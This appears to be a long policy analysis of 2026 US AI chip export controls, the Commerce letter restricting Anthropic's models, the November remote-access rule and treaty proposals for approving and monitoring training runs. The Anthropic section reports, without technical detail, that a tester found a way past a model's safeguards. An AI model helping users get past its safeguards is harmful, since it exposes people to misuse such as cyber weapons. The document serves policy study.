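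The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 21 January 2026 by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present, despite opposition from within the White House (Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026)). The committee's version would also ban sales of Nvidia's stronger Blackwell chips to China for at least two years (Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026)). It would write important security requirements from BIS's H200 rule into law, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026). A later administration could not then drop those requirements by issuing a new rule.

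In June, Mast proposed an amendment on integrated circuits (House Rules Committee, 2026). Stanciuc reported that Congress was still moving to tighten chip controls in mid-November.

Congressional notification would make it harder for a president to quietly trade away a chip control. It would also let members of Congress, who have their own political reasons to approve or block sales, bargain over individual ones. The committee published the licensing records a week after Huang resigned over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US intelligence had reportedly identified as a Chinese asset. The scandal may have made Congress more willing to release the records, although both parties had been asking about the licences for almost a year.

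Huang was due to brief three House committees in private on 1 December. Mast's committee had asked Kessler to testify early that month, but as of 20 November he had not publicly agreed, according to Eastland and Ford. Lutnick had agreed to brief the Senate Banking Committee but had not set a date.

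## Licences for using AI models and rented computing, June to November 2026

Engineers in Shanghai can rent a thousand Nvidia H100 AI chips in a Malaysian data centre, send in a training job over the internet and download the finished model without the chips leaving Malaysia. Anyone who types a question to an AI model also uses distant computers, but gets only an answer back. In 2026 US officials tried to license both kinds of remote use. In June they sent a letter about two AI models to the developer Anthropic, and in November they issued a rule on data centres. Export licensing applies to exports, so both times they had to treat remote use as an export or find another way to regulate it.

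### Is remote use an export?

BIS used to license the shipment of chips to a data centre but not the rental of computing on those chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS guidance that a cloud provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

In May 2025 BIS qualified that answer. It warned that supplying chips or services to a data centre that trains AI models for China-based companies was a "red flag" for weapons or military-intelligence use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A foreign company that did such training could be added to the Entity List if the model could support those uses. But BIS did not say that every such rental needed a licence.

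Many members of Congress thought BIS needed a new law to go further. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025 to extend export controls to remote use. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reported that he told Congress the existing physical controls did not cover such use. The House passed the bill in January 2026, by 369 votes to 22 according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, but it had not become law by mid-November. National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China’s remote access* reported that the chairmen of three House committees asked on 12 November for it to be included in the annual defence bill.

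BIS had urged Congress to pass the bill, which suggests that it didn't already have the power. But agencies also ask Congress to confirm powers they already claim, because a clear statute is easier to defend in court, so this evidence against BIS is not conclusive.

### The letter to Anthropic

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the Commerce Department that imposed a licence requirement on that company alone. Anthropic said the department ordered it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including access by foreigners living in the United States and by Anthropic's own foreign employees.

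Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) called this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and the company Legion Legaltech sued the government over it on 23 June. On 26 June the government permitted selected US organisations to use the models. On 30 June it withdrew the letter, with commitments attached, ending a requirement that had lasted 18 days.

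Officials described the danger as users getting past the safeguards on Fable, which an American criminal could do as easily as a foreign one. But export law reaches foreigners, so officials who wanted to use it had to base the order on nationality. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The worldwide shutdown was closer to that request than the order was.

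### Why Anthropic?

Sacks described the letter as a reluctant last resort. He said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had shown officials a way past Fable's safeguards. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing. Sacks said the bypass could give users a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic refused to act on it, putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

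Anthropic said a tester had found a narrow bypass that exposed a few minor weaknesses. It said the government had known about these weaknesses before Fable's release and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had them too. If that is right, the letter could have done little to keep the capability from foreign users, who could switch to another model.

Amazon's reported role helps the government's case, since an investor in Anthropic had no obvious reason to exaggerate a problem that could take Anthropic's models off the market. But a credible report that a bypass existed doesn't show how dangerous it was. The two sides disagreed about the danger, and outsiders could not test either claim without the technical details.

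The case for a political motive rests on an earlier dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In February the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which Rozenshtein called legally dubious and the company was still fighting in court in June. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the Commerce letter, writing that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon had been right to remove Anthropic. The government also reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. Just Security wrote that it was unclear why officials had singled out Anthropic, and that the supply-chain designation was leading some people to suspect deliberate targeting.

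Hegseth's remark shows that one cabinet member was pleased, but not that he influenced the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, reportedly issued the letter. The lack of similar orders is stronger evidence, but other developers may have fixed their problems when officials asked, or nobody may have shown officials a comparable bypass in their models. Anthropic's claim about GPT-5.5 therefore matters most. If GPT-5.5 had the same weaknesses and officials knew it, they treated two similar risks differently, and the Pentagon quarrel becomes the more likely reason.

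The quick withdrawal fits both accounts. A government that wanted to punish Anthropic could have kept the letter in place longer, although Rozenshtein noted that a long ban might have damaged confidence in the whole American AI industry. Commitments to strengthen the safeguards, unlike concessions in the Pentagon dispute, would be an ordinary licensing outcome, because BIS often approves an export once the applicant accepts conditions.

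The letter was probably a response to a real report of a problem, but its breadth and the earlier quarrel make a political motive hard to rule out. Officials could have reduced that suspicion by publishing a standard that applied to every developer.

### Was the letter lawful?

In its letter, Commerce cited two provisions, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. A section of the EAR covers military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, and a section of ECRA allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled, or why a provision about certain countries should cover a Canadian nurse or a Japanese student.

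Whether using a model exports anything is a harder question. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. Letting a foreign engineer at Anthropic work with the weights probably counts as releasing technology to her, which is a deemed export. Rozenshtein thinks export law applies most clearly to the weights, but he warns that controlling them could bar some of the researchers Anthropic would need to fix the safeguards.

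An ordinary user never receives the weights. He sends a question to Anthropic's computers and gets text back. There are two main arguments for treating that as an export anyway:

- **Users can copy the model's abilities.** In a process called distillation, someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused foreign developers of doing this to its models, so it can hardly dismiss the danger.
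- **The answers may be technology.** The EAR define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If a model tells a foreign user how to build a controlled cyber tool, that answer could be an export of technology.

Neither argument easily supports an order this broad. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. Most people who use a model are not distilling it. BIS also lets foreigners in the United States receive object code, the machine-readable version of a program, without treating it as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code, much as a developer can use a model's answers to imitate it.

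The second argument suits a control on particular answers, such as instructions for attacking a power grid. To justify cutting off every foreign user, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block those answers, which depends on the disputed facts about the bypass.

Commerce could have tried to use an existing control on model weights. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, created this control in January 2025 for certain advanced models whose developers keep the weights private. It was still in the regulations in June 2026, but BIS had said a year earlier that it would not enforce the rule. A control on weights also would not have reached people who only used the models online.

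Treasury's sanctions power extends further in one respect, since the sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But Congress excluded "informational materials" from that power, and a model's answers arguably fall under the exclusion. Legion Legaltech raised a similar objection in its lawsuit in the federal district court in Washington. The EAR similarly exempt widely distributed software, which may have helped Anthropic.

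ECRA blocks most ordinary challenges to BIS's decisions, so a free-speech argument may be a plaintiff's best chance of a hearing. The government withdrew the letter a week after the complaint was filed, so its lawyers could easily argue that there was nothing left for a judge to stop. A company that receives the next such letter therefore could not be any surer of its rights than Anthropic was.

### The November rule on data centres

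BIS took a different legal route to rented computing. Its 132-page interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, took effect on 19 November 2026, with public comments due by 19 January 2027. BIS attached the control to the chips, which had left the United States or were otherwise under US jurisdiction, and to what the data centre did with them, rather than simply declaring a rental to be an export.

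An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre, anywhere outside the United States, that provides or will provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies based in Macau or Country Group D:5, which includes China. BIS reviews these applications case by case. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the processing scores of all the chips involved, so a buyer can convert the threshold into hardware by dividing it by the score of one chip:

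| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

These figures come from National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Nvidia sells B300s in racks of 72, so four racks are enough to reach the threshold. As chips get faster, it will take fewer of them to reach it, as happened with the limits on supercomputers in the 1990s.

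Suppose a data centre operator in Spain bought 2,000 H100s in 2025 for European customers. In January 2027 it agrees to rent 1,000 of them to the French subsidiary of a Chinese carmaker. The chips don't move, but BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)". The operator needs a licence for it because the rented chips have a combined TPP of about 15.8 million and the subsidiary's parent is in China. It would need one even if it had played no part in importing the chips.

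This approach has some precedent in the safeguard plans for supercomputers, which also barred buyers from letting outsiders run programs remotely without permission. But those buyers had accepted the restriction as a condition of a licence, whereas the Spanish operator may have bought its chips with no such condition. WilmerHale doubts that Congress gave BIS the authority to impose every part of the rule, especially where a foreign company provides the service.

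The rule counts two or more data centres together if they are linked, even only digitally, so that they share work and copy data as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't stay under the limit by putting 500 H100s in Madrid and 500 in Lisbon if it runs them as one system for a Chinese customer. But the same customer could apparently rent 500 chips from each of two unconnected operators without either operator needing a licence under this threshold.

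Law firms describe the total slightly differently. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to track computing for each group of related customers, but WilmerHale describes BIS as combining the access that covered companies receive. The difference would matter to a data centre with ten small Chinese customers renting 100 H100s each, since each customer is far below the threshold but their combined total exceeds it.

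The threshold is also based on computing speed, regardless of how long a customer rents the chips. A company that rents 700 H100s for a year stays below it and gets about 6.1 million chip-hours, while one that rents 800 for a day exceeds it and gets only 19,200. A limit on total computation would better indicate what a customer could train, but someone would have to measure every job.

### Checking the customer's customers

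Chip sellers often don't know who rents their chips from a data centre. BIS now expects a seller to get information about how the data centre checks its customers, and to be able to hand that information over. The checks must cover direct and indirect ownership, because BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from avoiding the rule through spin-offs and restructuring. If the data centre won't or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes the seller knows of a forbidden use until the seller resolves the doubt.

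A seller who is unsure about a customer may find it easier to drop the customer than to prove the customer harmless. Companies may therefore turn away legal business without any record of a denial, so a licensing office can restrict more computing than it formally refuses. BIS also gave itself a new power to tell individual companies that they need a licence for named customers or destinations, much as it had told Anthropic in June.

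The rule also covers some customers with no Chinese owner. If a French developer rents chips above the threshold to train a model for a Chinese bank, or to supply the bank with one, the data centre needs a licence, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) and Katten explain. Without this provision, a Chinese company could avoid the licence requirement by paying an outside developer to train the model.

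Most of the tests, however, concern the customer:

| Test in the rule | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters | The customer |
| Who directly or indirectly owns the customer | The customer |
| How much computing power the data centre provides | The capacity |
| Whether someone is training a model for a covered company or supplying it with one | The job and who gets the result |
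| Whether the system only recommends products, services or content | The job |

The licence requirement would apply to a Chinese hospital that rented 800 H100s to train a model for reading cancer scans, but not to a Swiss company that used the same chips to design a cyber weapon, although other controls might apply to the company. BIS could consider the hospital's purpose when it reviewed the application, but it could require a licence without knowing anything about the job.

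The customer's nationality is a crude measure of risk, but it is relevant because Chinese companies may have to share their work with the Chinese state. A company's headquarters is also much easier to check than its computing jobs. In 1985, US officials who considered screening the programs run on supercomputers also leaned towards a ban by nationality because it was easier to administer.

### The exemption for recommender systems

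BIS exempted computing used only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks, filters or suggests products, services or content. A Chinese shopping company can therefore rent a large cluster in Spain to decide which shoes to show each shopper. The supplier has to tell BIS who its customer is, how it checked the customer and how much computing power the customer receives.

The exemption makes sense as a judgement about risk, since choosing which video to play next is much less dangerous than designing a weapon. It also protects a large source of business for data centres. Either motive would lead to the same wording, and the public evidence doesn't show which mattered more.

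The exemption is hard to check. BIS requires that the system be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for recommendations, and anything that generates text, images, video or software does not qualify. If the shopping company uses the cluster for recommendations by day and trains a chatbot on it at night, it loses the exemption. The chips look the same in both cases, so the data centre would have to trust the customer, inspect the software or monitor what the chips were doing.

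BIS also seems to have contradicted itself. Katten found that the introduction to the rule lets operators serving recommender systems continue for 90 days and then requires a licence, while the rule itself exempts them. If a company relies on the exemption, officials could still require a licence after the 90 days.

### Did past rentals already need a licence?

A data centre that already provided significant computing power to covered companies when BIS published the rule has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Otherwise it will "face future export restrictions". Another backlog like the one in 2025 could leave an operator without an answer by the deadline.

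BIS also claimed that some of these rentals had been illegal for years. A rule from October 2023 required a licence to export advanced chips to another country if they were "for" a company based in China. BIS now says this included cases where a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's total computing power. It told companies that had broken this requirement to report themselves.

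The 2023 rule and the new threshold cover different data centres. A Chinese company that rents 400 of a centre's 600 H100s is its main user, so BIS would apply the 2023 rule even though the rental is below the new threshold. If the company instead rented 30,000 of a centre's 100,000 H100s, it would have less than half, and only the new rule would apply.

BIS can argue from the wording that if a data centre buys chips mostly to serve one Chinese company, they are in some sense "for" that company. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026), BIS also confirmed in June 2026 that advanced chips destined for companies based in China needed a licence wherever they were sent, and that its promise not to enforce the Diffusion Rule had not changed this.

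The objections are stronger. The 2023 rule did not expressly mention rented computing, and BIS's guidance on cloud services implied that the rule did not cover it. If renting to a Chinese company as the main user had always needed a licence, BIS could have said so in May 2025, when it described training for Chinese companies as a warning sign. BIS's support for the Remote Access Security Act also suggests that it saw a gap in the law. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) called the claims about past deployments "contestable".

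The claim gives officials considerable leverage, whatever their intentions. Many operators built data centres in Southeast Asia believing they could legally rent chips to Chinese customers. BIS can now investigate one operator and leave another alone, and both may need new licences from the same office. That makes it risky for either to challenge BIS's reading in court.

### Five countries and the end of the Diffusion Rule

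BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. The four Asian countries had become some of the largest importers of American AI chips as demand shifted out of China. Megaspeed, the company in the American smuggling investigation, rented Nvidia chips in the region to Chinese customers, and Singapore and Malaysia had opened their own inquiries.

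Companies with headquarters in the United States don't need these licences, provided that their suppliers report each sale to BIS. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor can. BIS could defend the difference on security grounds, because it can more easily demand records from an American parent company. The exemption still gives American companies an advantage unrelated to what customers run on the chips. The separate limit on renting to Chinese customers does apply to American companies' data centres abroad.

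That limit doesn't apply to data centres in the United States. BIS would have trouble treating a chip in Virginia as an export, so a Chinese company can rent the same computing power there without triggering the rule, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* points out. This probably reflects the limits of export law more than a judgement that such rentals are safe, although American investigators can at least enter data centres in the United States.

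BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule in the same rule, 18 months after announcing that it would not enforce it. The repeal removed the three groups of countries, the caps on chip purchases and the control on model weights, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, so it can still control many chips made abroad.

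The new threshold is stricter in one way than the Diffusion Rule, which would have let most customers buy 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) a year without a licence. But the new threshold applies only to data centres that serve covered companies, while the Diffusion Rule would have limited whole countries.

The Diffusion Rule was itself partly a bargaining tool. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, described it as a compromise between controlling AI, promoting American products and gaining leverage over other governments. Its designers wanted countries to adopt American standards for keeping chips secure in return for receiving them. Under the new rule, BIS will judge applications for the five countries partly by how well each government enforces export controls and cooperates with BIS. Those criteria also bear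 on diversion, but BIS has published no cap or formula, so each government will have to rely on BIS's judgement.

Repealing the control on model weights also leaves BIS without a published rule for cases like Anthropic's. If officials want to restrict a model again, they will have to write a new rule or send another letter.

### Who wrote the rule?

BIS (2026) said in a press release that the data-centre rule had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's foreign-policy and security staff. The rule still went out in the name of Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS. UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies’ remote access to AI chips* reports that Christopher Padilla, a former under secretary of commerce, called the announcement unprecedented and a possible sign that cooperation between departments had broken down.

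The announcement followed a public quarrel over Megaspeed. On 13 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to put the company on the Entity List. "Commerce has the pen," he said, according to Boston 25 News' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

Three days later President Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. Trump was guessing about another official's reasons, but if he was right, the Commerce Department delayed restricting a suspected smuggler to protect the trade truce, which would be a clear case of politics overriding concerns about risk.

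Commerce and the Justice Department gave a different account, saying that Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and inspected Megaspeed with Singapore's police the next month, before Justice took over the criminal case. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed by then, which makes the delay less harmful, and officials may also have worried about disturbing a criminal investigation. But neither point explains why four other departments or offices thought the company belonged on the list.

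The timing of the November rule also looks political, because it came out the week after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, said the Huang scandal had driven the rule, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. The scandal can't be the whole reason, because Gear Live's *The US Is Reportedly Drafting a Rule to Stop China Renting* (2026) relayed a late August report by The Information that Commerce was drafting a rule on remote access. The scandal may well have settled a months-long argument between departments.

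Trade bargaining is a weaker explanation. The rule came out on the day Trump left for Asia and took effect on the day he was due to meet President Xi Jinping. Officials could have wanted something new to bargain with at that meeting, but the rule also put the truce at risk. China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion, said it broke an understanding between the two countries and promised countermeasures. Washington did not publicly name a concession it would accept in return for withdrawing the rule, and Chinese companies were using a gap in the law. The security reason is therefore convincing, even if a scandal helped to get the rule published.

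## Proposals for approving AI workloads

Under the November 2026 data-centre rule, American officials look mainly at who is renting the chips. Some researchers want governments to review the job itself, so that a company would need permission to train a large model even on chips it already owned. These researchers have written mostly about how to check what a data centre has run, and much less about who should approve a job and on what grounds.

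### From checking training runs to approving them

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an early and detailed design for checking how AI models are trained. Chips would occasionally save a copy of a model's weights. The developer would keep a record of the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and repeat parts of the training to confirm that the recorded process had produced the saved weights. Governments would also track chips from the factory, so that nobody could train on hidden ones.

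Inspectors could use this system to discover a forbidden run months later, but not to stop it. Shavit also listed rules that governments could enforce with it, including approval requirements for runs "considered overly likely" to produce models that threaten society or international stability. A government could attach conditions, such as better security against theft. He didn't specify in the list who would grant approval, and he left the choice of thresholds to future research.

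*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) suggests dividing control over large amounts of computing through digital "votes" and "vetoes" cast before a run starts. It calls the idea speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes chips that would start a frontier training run only after all parties had approved the workload. Stolen chips would also be less useful, since a thief could not get the approvals.

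*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023, revised 2025) proposes an international agency that would receive reports of computing use and agree on limits with its member countries "via discussion". The limits would then become law in each country. The phrase "via discussion" does not specify a voting rule.

Some of these researchers hope that checking AI workloads could replace blunter export controls. Shavit suggested that the United States and China might reverse some restrictions if they agreed on permitted uses for restricted chips and could verify compliance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that American companies could sell more chips if officials knew how buyers used them.

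### A draft treaty with two approvals

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote the fullest proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute wants governments to halt progress towards AI that far surpasses humans because it expects such AI to cause human extinction. The draft treaty would put the United States and China in charge.

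Each country would have 120 days to find its larger groups of AI chips and move them into declared, monitored facilities. This requirement would cover any connected group more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. That threshold is about a forty-seventh of the computing power at which the November 2026 rule takes effect. Companies could keep ownership of their chips, but governments would have to give 14 days' notice before anyone moved them.

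The treatment of a training run would depend on the total number of operations:

| Total operations | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval before the run, with monitoring possible during it |
| Above 10²⁴ | Ban, unless officials grant an exemption |

Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Developers have already carried out runs of the size the ban would cover. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

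For a run in the middle band, inspectors from the United States and China would both have to give written approval at the training site. The draft states, "Either may withhold approval or require modifications." The inspectors must confirm that the code uses only methods on an approved list, but the article on training doesn't limit their other reasons for refusing or require them to explain a refusal.

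A technical body would maintain the list and coordinate monitoring. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would oversee the body. The Council would act by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions. The body's director-general could change the thresholds at once if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

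The draft takes some of its terms from export licensing. It would apply a presumption of approval to chip sales between member countries and a presumption of denial to sales to countries outside the agreement.

### One review, step by step

Suppose a French company wants to train a model that writes software for factories, using 1,000 H100s and 3 × 10²³ operations. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, the run would take about three and a half days.

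The company's government would first report the training run to the technical body. The report would have to include all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of total operations. It would not have to state the run's purpose, although officials could ask for more documents. Officials could reject the run if they did not get enough access to the data, and they would decide what counted as enough.

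American and Chinese inspectors would then compare the code with the approved list and make their decisions. The article sets no deadline, so the review could easily last longer than the training. It also gives the company no way to appeal, although member countries would commit to a general process for settling disputes. France would have no vote on the run unless it had joined the Council.

During training, the technical body could ask for checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model, and test them. The company could make small changes that officials had approved in advance, as long as it reported them. The article doesn't cover larger changes, such as a new dataset, but presumably they would need fresh approval.

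If monitoring revealed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the technical body could pause the run until it judged that continuing was safe. Either Council member can veto the body's decisions, so the United States could apparently cancel a pause on an American run, but France could not cancel one on a French run.

The officials would also need to know whether the company was running the job it had declared. They could count chips, install cameras and measure power use, heat and network traffic. They could also repeat parts of the job on computers that both sides trusted, but Scher and Thiergart point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that this requires access to code that may be among the most sensitive information a government has.

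*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a way to collect evidence about a data centre's traffic without showing inspectors its contents. A device at the edge of the data centre would record a hash of all traffic going in and out. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The company would keep the original data, and inspectors could later demand that it send chosen pieces to a secure facility for checking.

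The inspectors could check a random sample of records instead of all of them. If a company had falsified a fraction *p* of its records, a random sample of *k* records would include at least one false one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. If one record in a thousand were false, a sample of 3,200 would give a 96% chance of finding one.

The gateway device would make it harder for the French company to get a second model out of the data centre unnoticed, but it wouldn't stop the company from secretly training one there. It also depends on guards or cameras to ensure that no cable bypasses it, and it can't reveal a second, undeclared data centre.

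| What the company might declare | What reviewers could check | What they must trust or judge |
|---|---|---|
| Total operations | Number of chips, running time, power use | Whether undeclared chips also contributed |
| Data | Whether training on it again gives matching results | Whether it would make the model dangerous |
| Code | Whether it uses only approved methods | Whether a new method should join the list |
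| Model | Its performance on tests | Whether it has abilities the tests miss |
| Purpose | Whether the code and data fit the stated purpose | What people will do with the finished model |

### What can be counted and what needs judgment

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) distinguishes three tasks, from least to most intrusive: measuring how much computing a job uses, identifying what kind of job it is, and checking details of its model or data. Many proposals use total operations as a threshold partly because measuring them requires only the first task.

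Counting operations is complicated because chips can work with numbers of different precision. Scher and colleagues count either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists several known ways developers can get around a limit on training, including fine-tuning an existing model, copying abilities from a larger one, and using more computing power after training ends.

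The number of training operations is only a rough measure of a model's danger. Scher and colleagues would prefer to set limits by what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations could in two years produce a model that would take 9 × 10²⁴ today. Someone would have to keep lowering the threshold and deciding by how much.

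Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that an expert panel regularly revise such limits. They would let tests of AI models inform the revisions but not rely on them to decide when to stop development, because the tests can miss dangers nobody has thought of. A panel that sets one limit for everyone still has to use judgment, but not about individual companies.

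Shavit gives an example of a rule that combines several measurements. If a developer used more than a set amount of computing to train a code-writing model by trial and error, the model could not score above a set limit on certain tests. Inspectors could apply this rule without asking what the developer intended. Whoever chose the tests and the numbers would have the discretion.

It is much harder to assess whether a workload has a dangerous purpose. Shavit notes that training a model for social benefit and training one for crime use the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. Sometimes even the code and data don't reveal the purpose. A model that finds flaws in factory software could help the factory's owner repair them or help an attacker shut the factory down. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) observes that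 malicious use often depends on "what is done with the results of some computation".

The draft treaty lets officials decide which methods to approve, which behaviour is worrisome and which activities deserve an exemption. Exemptions can cover medical technology, self-driving vehicles and anything else the director-general considers safe, unless a Council member objects. They can free a run from the 10²⁴ limit or give a smaller one a presumption of approval. A run's purpose could therefore strongly affect the outcome, even though the company doesn't have to state it in its initial report.

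Most of the technical proposals avoid the question of which workloads to allow. Baker and colleagues say that finding technical rules that achieve a policy's aims remains difficult, even if inspectors can verify compliance perfectly. Cankaya and colleagues explicitly do not address which workloads governments should permit. That is a reasonable division of labour for engineers, but even with a working device, governments would still have to decide who gets to train a model.

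### Several governments, one set of chips

Sastry and colleagues propose enforcing joint approval with multisignature cryptography, as does Belfield. Each government would hold a secret digital key and use it to sign a description of the job. The chips would check the signatures and start the job only if every government had signed. Sastry and colleagues compare this to the locks on nuclear weapons that need more than one authorised person to open.

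The number of signatures required determines how much power one government has. With five governments, the possibilities include:

| Signatures needed to start a job | Refusals needed to stop it |
|---|---|
| All five | One |
| Four | Two |
| Three | Three |
| One | Five |

If all five governments must sign, any one of them can block a harmless job. If one signature is enough, a government can approve a dangerous job at home. Requiring three of the five signatures prevents a single government from doing either, but three governments acting together could still block a harmless job or approve a dangerous one.

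In American export licensing, a department that misses its deadline is treated as having no objection. But if a chip has to wait for a government's signature, silence would have the same effect as refusal. Ansari lists this as an unsolved problem, along with how to choose the governments that sign.

Aarne and Petrie would mostly have governments vote on rules instead of individual jobs. They propose adding to each AI chip a secure processor that would enforce a shared set of rules, such as a ban on training above a certain size without safety tests. In their basic version, every member of a small group of major states or blocs would have to sign any change to the rules. A company whose job met the rules could run it without asking anyone. A government would therefore have fewer chances to hold up a particular competitor, but it could still bargain over the rules.

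Aarne and Petrie considered letting a supermajority change the rules. Other governments could then join together against one country, for example by slowing down a type of chip used mainly by that country's companies. They expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason. But new dangers become harder to restrict as more governments hold a veto, because the government most willing to take risks can block the restriction.

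Each set of rules would expire after a period such as three months, so that everyone would have to install the latest version. This would give each government another way to exert pressure, because every chip could lock if one government refused to sign the next version. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller number of governments, such as a majority, extend the existing rules.

That solution has its own problems. If a majority must agree to an extension and there are only three governments, two could threaten to withhold it unless the third gave them something. If one signature were enough, a government could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest technical ways to prevent double signing, but leave the details to further research.

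### Abuse, privacy and the power of a few states

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that governments that controlled such a system could use it to advance their own interests. Besides vetoes, they suggest keeping the controls off personal devices and guaranteeing some computing that nobody could block. For example, a small group of chips could run anything, and a job that officials had once approved could stay approved permanently. They think this guarantee would be very hard to build into early versions of the system.

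They would also like rules that limit future rules, but they admit that it is hard to write a precise instruction for a chip that would prohibit favouring or harming a particular state. Governments would have to settle that kind of fairness among themselves.

Scher and colleagues concede that officials could abuse their system for authoritarian purposes, since it would centralise chips, monitor training and track researchers. They answer that the present course is more dangerous, because a handful of people in one company could end up controlling superintelligence. This argument persuades only people who think that superintelligence is fairly likely and that a treaty could stop it.

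They suggest three safeguards, which are shared control between countries, narrow powers and transparency. Their draft shares control, at least between Washington and Beijing. It does less to keep powers narrow, because an inspector can refuse a run without giving a reason.

They defend the two countries' dominance by saying that it reflects who leads in AI and that a smaller Council could act faster. Other powerful states could join later. Aarne and Petrie offer smaller states somewhat more say, suggesting that these states could form a bloc with a single shared vote.

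To protect privacy, the draft requires access to training data to be supervised and logged, and forbids inspectors from taking data or storage devices from the site. But the technical body would share information about declared runs with the United States and China, and could demand a copy of the finished model. The French company would have to trust that none of this would reach its American and Chinese competitors. Military and intelligence data centres could get less intrusive inspections, which Scher and colleagues admit might look unfair.

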